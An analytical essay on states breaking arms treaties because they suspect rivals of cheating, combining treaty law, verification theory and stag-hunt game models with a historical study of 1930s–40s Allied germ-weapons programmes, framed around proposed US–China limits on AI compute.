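# Breaking Arms Treaties Because the Rival Is Thought to Be Cheating: Historical Cases and AI Compute Agreements

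## Arms treaties, suspicion and the questions to put to each case

In an arms treaty, states agree to give up or limit a weapon on condition that others do the same. Governments have broken, left or refused to join such treaties, saying that the other side was already cheating. Sometimes they were right and sometimes they were wrong, and in some cases it is hard to tell whether the accusers believed the charge. The charge recurs in the history of biological weapons, nuclear testing, long-range missiles and the nuclear agreements with North Korea and Iran.

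It is puzzling when a state signs a ban, comes to suspect that its rival is breaking it, and then secretly breaks it too. If the ban was worth signing, exposing the rival or openly leaving the treaty to rearm would seem to make more sense, and if the suspicion is mistaken, secret cheating destroys an agreement that was working. Part of the explanation may be that many arms treaties resemble what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint compliance to cheating alone but would rather cheat than be the only one to comply. Believing that the rival is cheating can then be enough to change a government's choice. Because that belief can explain a violation, a government that wanted the weapon anyway can claim to hold it and pose as the injured party.

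The United States and China would face the same difficulty if they agreed to limit AI compute (the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the work done on them). Such an agreement, so far only a proposal, would limit or monitor large uses of these chips. In the version that Daley (2026) examines in *Proving the Negative*, each state would have to declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation and submit it to monitoring. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how even their looser understanding on military AI will work.

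### Obligation, violation and withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the agreement is called. Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and may not cite its own domestic law as an excuse. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it (given its final consent to be bound) need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends when the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

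A state commits a violation when it does something that a treaty in force forbids it to do. This definition deliberately excludes a state that builds a thousand missiles when no treaty limits them, and a state that makes a banned weapon without having joined the ban. People often blur this distinction when they talk about a rival's "cheating", but it affects what a false belief can explain. A government that builds more bombers because it wrongly thinks its rival is doing so may start an arms race, but it commits no violation if no treaty limits its bombers.

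Withdrawal means leaving a treaty openly, whether or not its terms allow it. Treaties usually do allow it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that their exit provisions mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, both let a party leave if it disclosed the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those cases, the departing state must give twelve months'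 notice.

A rival's violation opens another way out. If one party to a two-party treaty violates a provision essential to its purpose, which the Vienna Convention calls a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend it. Treaties with many parties are harder to end, since that takes the unanimous agreement of the others, but a single party may suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". That description would seem to fit a weapons ban rather well. A state that relies on any of this must notify the others, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. (The Convention took effect in 1980 and covers only later treaties, but it leaves in place whatever rules already bound states independently of it.)

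An actual breach by a rival gives a state a lawful remedy, but suspicion alone does not. A secret counter-programme is a violation even when the suspicion is correct, because the treaty stays in force until a party ends or suspends it.

### Checking and punishing

Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, using satellites, sensors, records and inspections. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says verification should detect violations, deter them, and let a complying state show that it is complying. The third purpose matters a good deal when a state is wrongly suspected, because a denial alone cannot clear it when a guilty state would issue the same one.

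UNIDIR considers complete verifiability unachievable but also unnecessary, since even a modest chance of discovery gives a potential violator reason to worry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the standard the United States has used is confidence that it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. What counts as "significant" and "in time" is a matter of judgement. States that regard each other as enemies tend to judge severely, and may see even a small or accidental violation as dangerous.

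Much of the checking between the great powers relies on national technical means: a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors. Their great advantage is that a state can use them without the other side's cooperation, and some treaties forbid the parties to interfere with them. Michael Krepon traces the first such protection of monitoring satellites to 1972, in the ABM Treaty and the accompanying interim agreement on offensive missiles. The drawback is that the results belong to one government, which, as UNIDIR points out, has to take care that publishing them does not reveal what its sensors can do. A government may therefore be sure of a violation that it cannot prove to anyone else, or claim to be sure when nobody outside can check. The difficulty of proving a violation helps explain why a suspicious state might respond in secret rather than make its case in public.

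Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of discovery will not deter a potential violator unless he also fears consequences that outweigh his gains. Deterrence by penalty means discouraging a violation through fear of what will follow once others discover it. Iklé, who later headed the American government's arms control agency, considered world opinion and political reactions as well as military ones, but he doubted that opinion and political reactions would count for much without a military response.

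*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the two kinds of military response that Iklé distinguished. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty. They are a weak deterrent because a violator gains if it isn't caught and, if it is, ends up roughly where it would have been without the treaty. With punitive measures, the injured side arms beyond that level, so that the violator ends up worse off than if it had complied. But the punisher must also spend money and risk a faster arms race, so the threat works only if the violator believes the other side will accept that expense and risk. The violator must also think it still has something to lose, and a government convinced that its rival is already cheating may have given up on the treaty.

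### Three parts that a belief can play

UNIDIR distinguishes three sorts of compliance question: suspicions, allegations and findings. A suspicion is a belief that someone holds, an allegation is a claim made to others, and a finding comes from some procedure for settling the matter. A government may act on a suspicion it never voices, or make an allegation it does not believe. UNIDIR therefore wants treaty bodies to be able to tell genuine allegations from politically motivated ones. Historians have a similar task when they ask what a belief about the rival contributed to a decision, and it helps to have separate words for the possible answers.

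A *motive* is a belief that decision-makers held before they decided and that changed their decision. Suppose two bakers on the same street have agreed to stay closed on Sundays. One Sunday, Anna smells fresh bread from Ben's shop, concludes that he is selling, and opens her own shop the following Sunday. Without that belief, she would have stayed closed, so it is a motive even if Ben was only baking for his daughter's wedding.

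A *justification* is a belief that someone gives staff, allies or the public to win their support for a decision, whether or not it changed that decision. Suppose instead that Anna's rent has gone up and she has already decided to open on Sundays, but her assistants object. She does think that Ben is selling, so she tells them about the smell of bread, and they agree to come in. The belief persuaded the assistants but had no effect on Anna's decision.

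A *pretext* is a stated reason that the speaker does not believe. In this version, Anna has walked past Ben's shop and found it dark and locked, but she still tells her assistants that he is selling.

Motive, justification and pretext can overlap. If Anna opens on Sundays because of what she believes about Ben, and then uses the same belief to persuade her assistants, the belief is both her motive and her justification. A pretext cannot be the speaker's own motive, but it can become the motive of people who accept it. Assistants who believe Anna's false story may sincerely work on Sundays because of it. This matters much more in weapons programmes, which employ thousands of people who know about the rival mostly what their superiors tell them.

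It also follows that a belief can be reasonable without being anyone's reason for acting. Daley, writing about the politics of verification, observes that political actors sometimes use genuine uncertainty strategically, by treating any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Even though the uncertainty is real, it may not be the reason for their opposition.

### Five questions

The following questions help to establish whether a belief about the rival was a motive.

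1. **Did the belief come before the decision?** If it arose afterwards it cannot have caused the decision, though it may have helped to keep a programme going. The order can be difficult to establish, because a large programme may grow out of several decisions spread over years.
2. **Did the people who decided hold it?** What scientists, officers or spokesmen believed is evidence about the decision only so far as they shaped it, or knew the minds of those who did.
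3. **Did they say it in private?** People have less reason to perform in a closed meeting or a diary than in a speech. They may have some reason even so, since a minister often has colleagues to win over.
4. **Did another reason suffice?** Anna's rent would have been enough. In the same way, leaders may think a weapon worth having whatever the rival does, or scientists may see in it a way to get funds for their field.
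5. **Did conduct change when the belief was corrected?** If Anna hears about the wedding and closes again on Sundays, that is good evidence that her belief about Ben had mattered. If she stays open, something else is keeping her open.

If the belief came too late, or if the people who decided never held it, it was not a motive for the original decision. Answers to the other questions only make a motive more or less likely. The question about another sufficient reason is probably the most important of these. It is also probably the hardest to answer, because it requires judging what would have happened without the belief, and because two reasons may each have been enough. Conduct after a correction is easier to observe but also easier to misread. By the time Anna learns the truth, she may have hired someone for Sundays and come to depend on the takings. Weapons programmes likewise acquire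 employees and patrons, so a programme's survival after the correction is better evidence of what sustained it than of what began it. Sometimes the correction never reaches the people in charge, or they do not believe it.

### Why the answers stay uncertain

States that secretly break a treaty tend to keep the records secret too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that all contemporary documents on the Soviet offensive programme remain classified, and that none of the officers and officials who ran it has spoken of it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of what outsiders know comes from former staff of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian branch, and even its managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership reached its decisions. Their testimony can be good evidence of what employees heard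 about the Americans, but it is much weaker evidence of what the Politburo believed.

The American record is far more open than the Soviet one. Zilinskas notes that most of the documents explaining President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American offensive programme are available to the public. This difference makes the two sides hard to compare. If nobody can find a private American statement of some belief, that is some evidence that officials did not hold it, because historians have been able to look. The lack of a Soviet statement is much weaker evidence.

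Memoirs and interviews fill some of the gap, but the people who provide them have their own interests. Someone who worked on a forbidden weapon has an obvious reason to remember that everyone thought the other side was doing the same, since this makes the breach look like self-defence. A defector may want to make his story valuable to his new hosts. Neither is necessarily lying, because people can come to believe the reasons they have given for years. Sceptics can have interests too. Roberts suggests that some of America's partners found it more convenient to dispute its evidence of violations than to help punish them.

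A note written before the decision by someone who had a say in it is therefore better evidence than a great many later recollections. Few such notes are available for the secret programmes. Without them, historians can usually judge only what is likely, and that judgement may differ for the leaders and for the staff who carried out their orders.

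## Why a state that prefers a treaty may still break it

A government can want a treaty to last and intend to keep it, but still break it because it thinks the rival may already be cheating. It may do this even if it thinks the rival is probably honest. How much suspicion it takes depends on what the government stands to lose.

### The suspicion threshold

In a simple model, two states are bound by a treaty that bans a weapon. Each decides whether to comply or cheat without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing. The numbers are illustrative, and only the differences between them matter.

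| | The rival complies | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The state complies | 4 | 0 |
| The state cheats | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, because a state does better by complying if the other complies (4 rather than 3) and by cheating if the other cheats (2 rather than 0). It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but could each leave to catch hares alone.

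A state would comply if it were sure that its rival was complying and cheat if it were sure that its rival was cheating, but usually it is sure of neither. Let q be its suspicion, the probability it assigns to its rival cheating. The expected payoff is 4(1 − q) from complying and 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q from cheating. The two are equal when q is 1/3.

More generally, let g be what complying gains if the rival complies (here 4 − 3 = 1) and h what cheating gains if the rival cheats (here 2 − 0 = 2). Complying is the better choice as long as g(1 − q) is larger than hq, so the suspicion threshold is

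q* = g / (g + h)

If the state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, the expected value of cheating is 2.6 and that of complying is 2.4. The state should therefore cheat, even though it likes joint compliance best and thinks the rival is probably complying.

Now suppose that complying alone would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0. Then h rises to 12 and q* falls to 1/13, a little under 8 per cent. The state values joint compliance as much as before and ranks the four outcomes in the same order, but very little suspicion is now enough to make it cheat. A government might see an AI compute agreement this way if it thought advanced AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals.

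The same numbers help explain why a suspicious state might cheat in secret rather than leave the treaty openly. Suppose the rival would rearm as soon as it received notice of withdrawal. Open withdrawal then leads to both states having the weapon, which is worth 2. Secret cheating is worth 3 − q, which is more than 2 as long as there is any chance that the rival is complying. (This ignores any penalties for getting caught.) A frightened state and a greedy one therefore both have reason to cheat in secret, so secrecy alone is poor evidence of a state's motive.

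Beliefs matter here only because the state prefers joint compliance to having the weapon alone. If cheating alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would gain 1 by cheating against a rival that complies and 2 against a rival that cheats, so it would cheat whether or not it suspected its rival. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government in that position may sincerely believe that its rival is cheating, but that belief is not its reason for cheating.

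The "security dilemma" is that the weapons one state uses to protect itself tend to make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that wary states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when exploiting the other side would gain them little, and when they have a lot to gain from cooperating and a lot to lose if neither side does. Each of these conditions makes g larger or h smaller, and so raises the threshold. Jervis's remaining condition, that each side expects the other to cooperate, concerns q itself.

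Jervis's argument relies heavily on the assumptions that attackers sometimes have the advantage and that defensive weapons look like offensive ones. If defenders have the advantage, or if a defensive posture is recognisable as one, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and the security dilemma eases. A large advantage for the attacker can lower the threshold, and it can also make the temptation to cheat while the other side complies so strong that the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

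### How fear feeds on fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to, and so on. Schelling asked whether such fears could build on each other if both people reasoned correctly.

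He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being the victim at −0.5, so g and h are both 0.5 and the threshold is one half. He then supposed that each side might attack without good reason, through irrationality, by accident or because it secretly preferred war. If both sides know that this chance is 20 per cent for each of them, both hold back. If it is 80 per cent for one side and 20 per cent for the other, the less dangerous side attacks in self-defence, and its opponent, foreseeing this, attacks too.

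He found, apparently to his surprise, only two possibilities. Either the basic danger is large enough to make one side attack, or it isn't, and each side's fear of the other's fear adds nothing to it. This result assumes that both sides know the basic probabilities and know that the other knows them.

Schelling had to change the model to get a gradual spiral. In one version, people may shoot from nervousness, so each person's fear increases the other's. In another, a group whose members accept different levels of danger decides by vote. The version closest to arms control has a fallible warning system, which may miss a real plane or mistake a seagull for one. A side that grows more afraid of attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. That gives the other side reason to act on weaker evidence too. Under a treaty, the counterpart would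 be an intelligence service that reports violations on weaker evidence when its government is worried.

The logic of the threshold is the same for surprise attack and cheating, but treaty partners probably have more chances to stop. A mistaken attack starts a war, whereas a state that wrongly suspects a violation may have time to look again.

### How suspicion spreads

As Schelling's example of the voters suggests, fear can also grow because states may differ in how much suspicion they will tolerate. Suppose that some states would cheat regardless, and that the thresholds of the others are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. These states can be the many parties to one treaty, or the different kinds of government that a single rival might turn out to have, in which case the percentages are probabilities.

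If 10 per cent of states would cheat regardless, no other state joins them, because even the most nervous of the others will accept a risk of 20 per cent. If 25 per cent would cheat regardless, the states with thresholds between 20 and 25 per cent decide to cheat too. They make up one twelfth of the uncommitted states and bring the total to 31 per cent. States with thresholds up to 31 per cent then cheat as well, and the share climbs to 39, 49, 61, 76 and 95 per cent and then to everyone. The tipping point is 20 per cent. If 21 per cent would cheat regardless, the climb takes a few more steps, but every state still ends up cheating.

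A government that can work out how the others will reason can go straight to the last of these steps and cheat at once. This can happen even if no committed cheats exist, as long as everyone believes they do and believes that everyone else thinks so too.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a much smaller trigger than this can start an arms race. In its model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how reluctant it is to build, for financial, political or moral reasons, but not how reluctant its rival is. A very few governments have so little reluctance that they would build whatever the rival did. Slightly more reluctant governments then build because of the small risk of facing one of these, even more reluctant governments build because they might face either group, and so on. Under some conditions this reasoning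 extends to every possible government, and an arms race is certain even though almost all of them would have preferred to avoid it.

Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition requires, in effect, that whatever share of governments one expects to build, at least as large a share would build in response. The example with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 fails this test because it has a gap at the bottom of the scale. Hardly any government responds to a small risk, so a small fear dies out. Their result therefore depends on costs varying widely and independently, with no such gap. It no longer holds if each government has a fairly good idea of the other's costs, or if the preferences of just one of them are common knowledge. They contrast their model with an earlier one by Andrew Kydd (1997), which has only greedy states and states that want security. With no states in between to pass the fear along,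 the security-seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

Small errors of observation can also lead to the same trouble. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes two people who each decide whether to invest in a venture. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out pays nothing. Each person observes θ with a slight private error. If θ is below 0, investing is a bad idea whatever the other person does, and if θ is above 1, it is always a good idea.

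Someone who reads a value just above 0 will stay out. The partner's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is nearly an even chance that the partner has seen a value below 0 and will stay out too. Investing would therefore lose about a half on average. Once both see this, investing at a slightly higher reading is not safe either. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher readings up to one half, where investing is just worthwhile against a partner who is as likely to stay out as to join. A similar argument works downwards from 1 and stops at the same point.

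van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved the general result for games with two players and two choices: as the errors shrink towards nothing, the players have to make the "risk-dominant" choice. In a symmetric game like the one in the table, this is the choice that does better against an opponent equally likely to do either thing. A state would therefore comply only if its threshold were above one half. With the numbers in the table the threshold is one third, so both states would cheat, without either having any particular evidence against the other. The assumptions that do the work are that each side sees the situation with its own private error, and that extreme situations, in which one choice is right whatever the other side does, are at least possible.

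Treaties with many parties may be even more fragile. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares several rules for predicting what a larger group will do. Suppose cooperating is worth 1 if everybody cooperates and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice is worth a fixed amount. Under one well-known rule, two players cooperate if the safe choice is worth less than 0.5, but ten players cooperate only if it is worth less than about 0.18. Other rules give different thresholds, and under one of them group size makes no difference.

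This analysis probably overstates how far governments reason. Morris and Shin offer their method as a shortcut for predicting outcomes and do not claim that it describes the subtle reasoning of real players. A cabinet may well go through two rounds of "they will think that we will think", but it is unlikely to go through ten.

### Second-order suspicion

Two rounds of suspicion can be enough to break a treaty. Suppose a minister is confident that the rival government prefers the treaty and has kept it so far. Her own laboratories have just bought equipment that is innocent but looks bad from outside. She thinks there is an even chance that the purchase has made the rival suspicious enough to cheat out of fear, so she must put the probability of its cheating at 50 per cent. She would cheat at any probability above one third, so she cheats, although neither government wanted the weapon for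 its own sake and neither had already broken the treaty.

This is second-order suspicion, a belief about what the other side suspects, and it calls for a different remedy from ordinary distrust. If the minister inspected the rival's laboratories, she would learn that the rival had not started yet, but she fears what it will do next. Letting the rival inspect her own laboratories would help more, because it could ease the rival's suspicion.

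Public statements matter more in these situations than their content would suggest. Morris and Shin point out that when everyone hears an announcement, each listener also learns what the others have heard. By the same reasoning, a charge of cheating can do more damage in public than in a private note, because every party learns that the accuser is suspicious and knows that the others have learned it too.

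### Talk and costly reassurance

Two governments that both want a treaty to work may not be able to reassure each other by saying so. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström treat an arms treaty without an enforcement authority as cheap talk too. As Robert Aumann had argued earlier, every government is better off if its rival stays unarmed, whether or not the government itself plans to arm. Every government therefore has a reason to sound peaceful, so peaceful words seem to carry no information.

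Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. They divide governments into three types. Normal governments would arm only if almost sure that the rival would. Very tough governments arm whatever either side has said. Fairly tough governments mainly want to do whatever the rival does. Normal and very tough governments both present themselves as doves, while fairly tough ones present themselves as hawks because they care most about finding out what the rival will do. If two hawks meet, each learns that the other is willing to match restraint, and neither arms. If a hawk meets a dove, both arm. If two doves meet, normal governments don't arm, and occasionally a very tough one takes advantage of this by arming.

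Harsh talk produces the benefit by separating the fairly tough governments from the doves. Once they are separated, fear cannot spread from the toughest governments to the mildest. When very tough governments are rare enough, this lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

This result is clever but fragile, because it requires both governments to interpret the messages in the same slightly odd way. The model also has equilibria in which they ignore the messages. Talk of this kind does not help if the problem is a faulty warning system or if striking first brings a large advantage. Whenever an arms race can be avoided, some normal governments will end up unarmed against a very tough one that claimed to be a dove.

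A state can also try to prove its good faith by making a sacrifice. In Kydd's 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, a state's early decisions about arms can show others which kind of state it is. But a sacrifice that is equally large for a frightened state and a state in the prisoner's dilemma cannot show which one is making it, however large it is, because the second state gains more from being trusted. In the table, a frightened state gains 2 when joint cheating becomes joint compliance, since it gets 4 instead of 2. A state in the prisoner's dilemma gains 3 from the rival's trust, because it can then cheat alone and get 5 instead of 2.

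An honest state can distinguish itself from a dishonest one by removing its own chance to cheat while the rival complies, for example by scrapping the factory that would make the weapon. A dishonest state would lose more by doing this, because it was planning to use the factory. But scrapping the factory also makes an honest state slower to respond if the rival is cheating. The governments with the most to fear from complying alone may therefore be the least willing to offer the best proof of their honesty.

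### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Experiments with paid volunteers give some idea of whether people pass up a better outcome because they are unsure of each other. Van Damme and Carlsson cite two from 1990, by Russell Cooper and colleagues and by John Van Huyck and colleagues, in which the subjects often failed to reach the outcome that was best for all. In Van Huyck's game, each member of a group chooses a level of effort. Each player's pay rises with the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses and falls with the player's own effort. Everyone does best if all choose the highest level, but a single low choice wastes the extra effort of the rest. The players quickly settled on the lowest level.

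People in such a game seem to have played safe in case somebody else did. Greed is not a good explanation, because nobody gains by letting the others down. Later experiments with related games had mixed results, and researchers still disagree about what guides the choice. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) proposes another rule, "relative salience", for how people weigh the option with the higher payoff against the one with less risk.

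van Damme and Carlsson also offer a bet as a thought experiment. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. They believe that many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first. The formula agrees with the hesitation: g is 10,000 and h is 90,000, so anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance of a refusal should decline.

These experiments are limited evidence about governments, because the volunteers play for small sums and have no spies, allies or long history with each other. Still, the results weaken the claim that sensible players will reach the best outcome just because they all want it.

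### Frightened cooperators and opportunists

A sceptic can accept all the arithmetic but object that it applies only to states that would rather cooperate but cheat out of fear. On this view, many states that break treaties signed them to restrain the other side and meant to cheat from the start.

Some states sign arms treaties they do not intend to keep. Britain and Germany agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. The British knew that Hitler's real strength was hard to judge, but thought the risk worth taking. Baliga and Sjöström call Hitler's approach an "insincere dovish strategy", and cite Goebbels's explanation in 1940 that Germany had hidden its aims from its enemies until it was well armed. British reassurance would not have helped, because Germany was not worried about British cheating.

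The disagreement affects policy. During the Cold War, people who blamed mutual distrust for the danger of war wanted the United States to be conciliatory, while those who blamed an undeterred aggressor wanted it to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström say their model cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that distrust is the problem. The assurance game cannot settle it either, for the same reason. It shows that fear can lead a state to break a treaty it prefers, but not how often this happens.

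Evidence about a particular government can help distinguish the two kinds of state, but peaceful statements and secrecy do not. Accepting inspections is only modest evidence of good faith, because even an opportunist with no hope of cheating alone would prefer joint compliance (4) to joint cheating (2). Refusing inspections is somewhat stronger evidence of bad faith, especially when they would bind both sides equally, but an honest state may also refuse because it has unrelated secrets to protect.

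The timing and size of a programme are better evidence of whether a state acted from fear or opportunism. A frightened state is likely to begin after bad news about its rival and to build roughly what it needs to counter the threat it perceives. An opportunist is more likely to begin when it has the money and the technology, or when others have stopped watching. Neither is conclusive, because a frightened government may exaggerate the threat and overbuild, and an opportunist may wait for a convenient accusation against its rival.

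The best evidence of whether a government broke a treaty from fear or opportunism comes from times when its suspicion was low. An opportunist cheats whatever it believes about its rival, while a frightened cooperator cheats only when its suspicion is above the threshold. If leaders thought the rival was complying and went ahead with the weapon anyway, that would count heavily against fear as their motive. If they held back until they received alarming reports, that would count in favour of it. This test works less well when complying alone would be a catastrophe. If the threshold is a 1/13 chance that the rival is cheating, a frightened government may never have been confident enough of its rival to comply, and its conduct would then look just like an opportunist's.

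## The mistaken belief in a German germ-weapons programme, 1934–1945

During the 1930s, officials in several countries suspected that Germany was preparing to use disease as a weapon. Germany was doing very little to prepare for this, but the suspicion helped to start or revive germ-weapons programmes in France, Britain, Canada and the United States. These programmes did not violate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the only treaty that dealt with germ weapons, because it did not forbid states to develop them.

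### What the Geneva Protocol left open

The Protocol bans the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not restrict research, production or stockpiling. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes it as a contract that binds the parties only towards each other, so that a state attacked with germs may reply with germs. Many governments stated explicitly when they joined that they would no longer be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the ban. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, says that these statements turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement and that it had no mechanism for verification.

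France ratified in 1926 with a reservation of this kind. Britain ratified in 1930, while the United States signed but did not ratify until 1975. A party that suspected Germany could therefore build a germ weapon without breaking or leaving the Protocol, and would have violated it only by using the weapon first. The episode is good evidence about whether a false belief can lead governments to arm, but much weaker evidence about whether it can lead them to break a treaty, since nobody had to choose between arming and complying.

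### Where the suspicion came from

The suspicion had some basis. Between 1915 and 1918 the German General Staff ran a sabotage campaign in neutral countries, infecting horses and other livestock that the Allied armies needed. The General Staff twice refused requests to use germs against people. *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (Davison 2005) describes this campaign and the programmes that followed, relying largely on the country studies in *Biological and Toxin Weapons* (Geissler and Moon 1999).

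France acted first. In 1922 André Trillat, who directed the navy's chemical research laboratory, wrote a report on germ warfare that stressed intelligence about German research. A commission of leading microbiologists met the following year, and military laboratories ran experiments until about 1926. The work then almost stopped until 1934. Davison attributes the lull to France's commitment to the Protocol. The University of Bradford's *La guerre biologique pendant la Seconde Guerre Mondiale* (2024) suggests that France was probably concerned about its position as the treaty's depositary, the state that keeps the official text. On either explanation, the Protocol seems to have restrained research that it did not prohibit.

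Davison, citing Geissler's research, reports that German interest in germ weapons in the 1920s came partly from worry about French and Soviet work. France and Germany were each treating the other's interest as a reason for their own. The Soviet Union had put a military agency in charge of chemical and biological weapons in 1925, and the agency's director reported in 1928 that germ warfare was feasible.

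In July 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed made the suspicion public. He had obtained documents that he was convinced came from a secret "Air Gas Attack" department of the German War Office. The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War* summarised his charge that the department had been taking measurements in Paris and London since 1931 to learn how an attacker could best infect the underground railways. The article included the caveat "assuming these documents to be authentic" and noted that the alleged experiments had begun before Hitler came to power. It then took for granted that if Germany had scientists doing such work, other countries must have them too.

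The German government called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity", according to the contemporary New Zealand newspaper report *War Horrors* (Papers Past). It denied that either the documents or the department existed. In the House of Commons, Stanley Baldwin noted the denial and said that the British government kept the vulnerability of London's underground under constant observation (Hansard, 1934). He refused to add anything when a member pressed him about the "very strong evidence".

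Ten years after the denial, an internal American history of wartime germ research still described Steed's documents as possibly genuine, as an online catalogue at the University of Oxford shows. But even genuine documents would have been evidence only of some experiments, not of a large programme backed by Germany's leaders.

### France and Britain prepare to retaliate

The French commission met in 1935 for the first time since 1923. Relations with Germany had deteriorated, and the press reports prompted French scientists to carry out experiments in the Paris Metro similar to those Steed had accused the Germans of conducting in the city. France opened a new laboratory in 1937 to advance offensive work, and further reports about Germany helped prompt its expansion in 1939. The German victory in 1940 ended most of this work.

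In Britain, Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, took up Steed's charge. He sent the documents to three eminent medical scientists, who were cautious about the contents but pointed out that the underground really was vulnerable. That made it less important whether Steed had been deceived. Late in 1936 the government set up a committee to report on whether germ warfare was practicable and what countermeasures to take.

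According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025), the British effort remained defensive until war broke out in 1939. In 1940 the bacteriologist Paul Fildes took charge of a small new biological department at Porton Down, the army's chemical defence station in Wiltshire. On 2 January 1942 ministers approved Hankey's proposal to make and store a weapon against German livestock. Hankey's terms of reference, summarised in The National Archives' *War Cabinet and Cabinet*, made protection the primary object. Subject to that, he could prepare what Britain would need if the enemy used germs first.

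In March 1944 Winston Churchill approved an order for half a million germ bombs from the United States. He told his colleagues in secret that he and his advisers believed "the only deterrent would be our power to retaliate". *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* (Jones and Lewis, 1987) prints this and many similar statements from the British archives. In April 1944 General Ismay, Churchill's representative with the Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Washington that neither country could consider using the weapon except in retaliation. In November an officer on the biological warfare sub-committee wrote that the less effective the project proved, "the better we are pleased".

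Jones and Lewis were answering the historian Barton Bernstein, who had asked how a secret weapon could deter anyone and suggested that British leaders might have been thinking of using germs first. Jones had headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry during the war, so he was not neutral. Bernstein's question is fair, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. But Britain did not yet have a usable bomb, and Jones and Lewis argue that announcing the project early would have invited an attack or spurred Germany on. The size of the bomb order also counts against Bernstein. Planners had meant it to cover retaliation against six cities. When they found that this would take about eight times as many bombs, the Chiefs of Staff did not increase the order.

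### The American decision

American officials were harder to persuade. In September 1939 a conference of army and public health officials judged the immediate threat minimal, and scientists who met in 1940 were still divided. In Canada, Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, had warned the head of the National Research Council in 1937 that Germany was ready to begin germ warfare. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* notes that nobody could ever demonstrate this. Banting gave Hankey a memorandum about germ warfare in November 1939. As the allies shared their concerns, each could easily mistake the others' alarm for independent confirmation.

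On 1 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences to survey germ warfare. Its committee reported in February 1942 that such warfare was feasible. In a letter of 29 April, quoted in the University of Oxford catalogue, Stimson told President Roosevelt that it was "dirty business" but that, in the light of the report, "I think we must be prepared". The US Army's history dates the American programme from this letter, although the army's Chemical Warfare Service had begun some research the year before. A civilian agency under George Merck, a pharmaceutical executive, took charge in August 1942. In spring 1943 the army opened a research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland, which eventually employed about 4,000 people.

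The committee considered what an enemy could do and found a real danger to people, livestock and crops, with an attack on American cattle the most urgent concern. This danger would have been a reason to prepare even if nobody could identify a German laboratory. American intelligence also worried, rightly, about Japan, which had a very large programme, killed thousands of people in experiments and used germ weapons in China. The programme's founder, the army doctor Ishii Shiro, had argued that germ weapons must be effective, since otherwise nobody would have bothered to ban them.

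### What Germany had really done

Grunden and Tuovinen report that American intelligence analysts concluded after the war that the German effort had been small, and attributed this to "Hitler's personal opposition to the use of biological weapons". Germany never made the work a priority, split it between several institutions and fell far short of the British and American programmes. Historians still disagree about Hitler's reasons for opposing these weapons.

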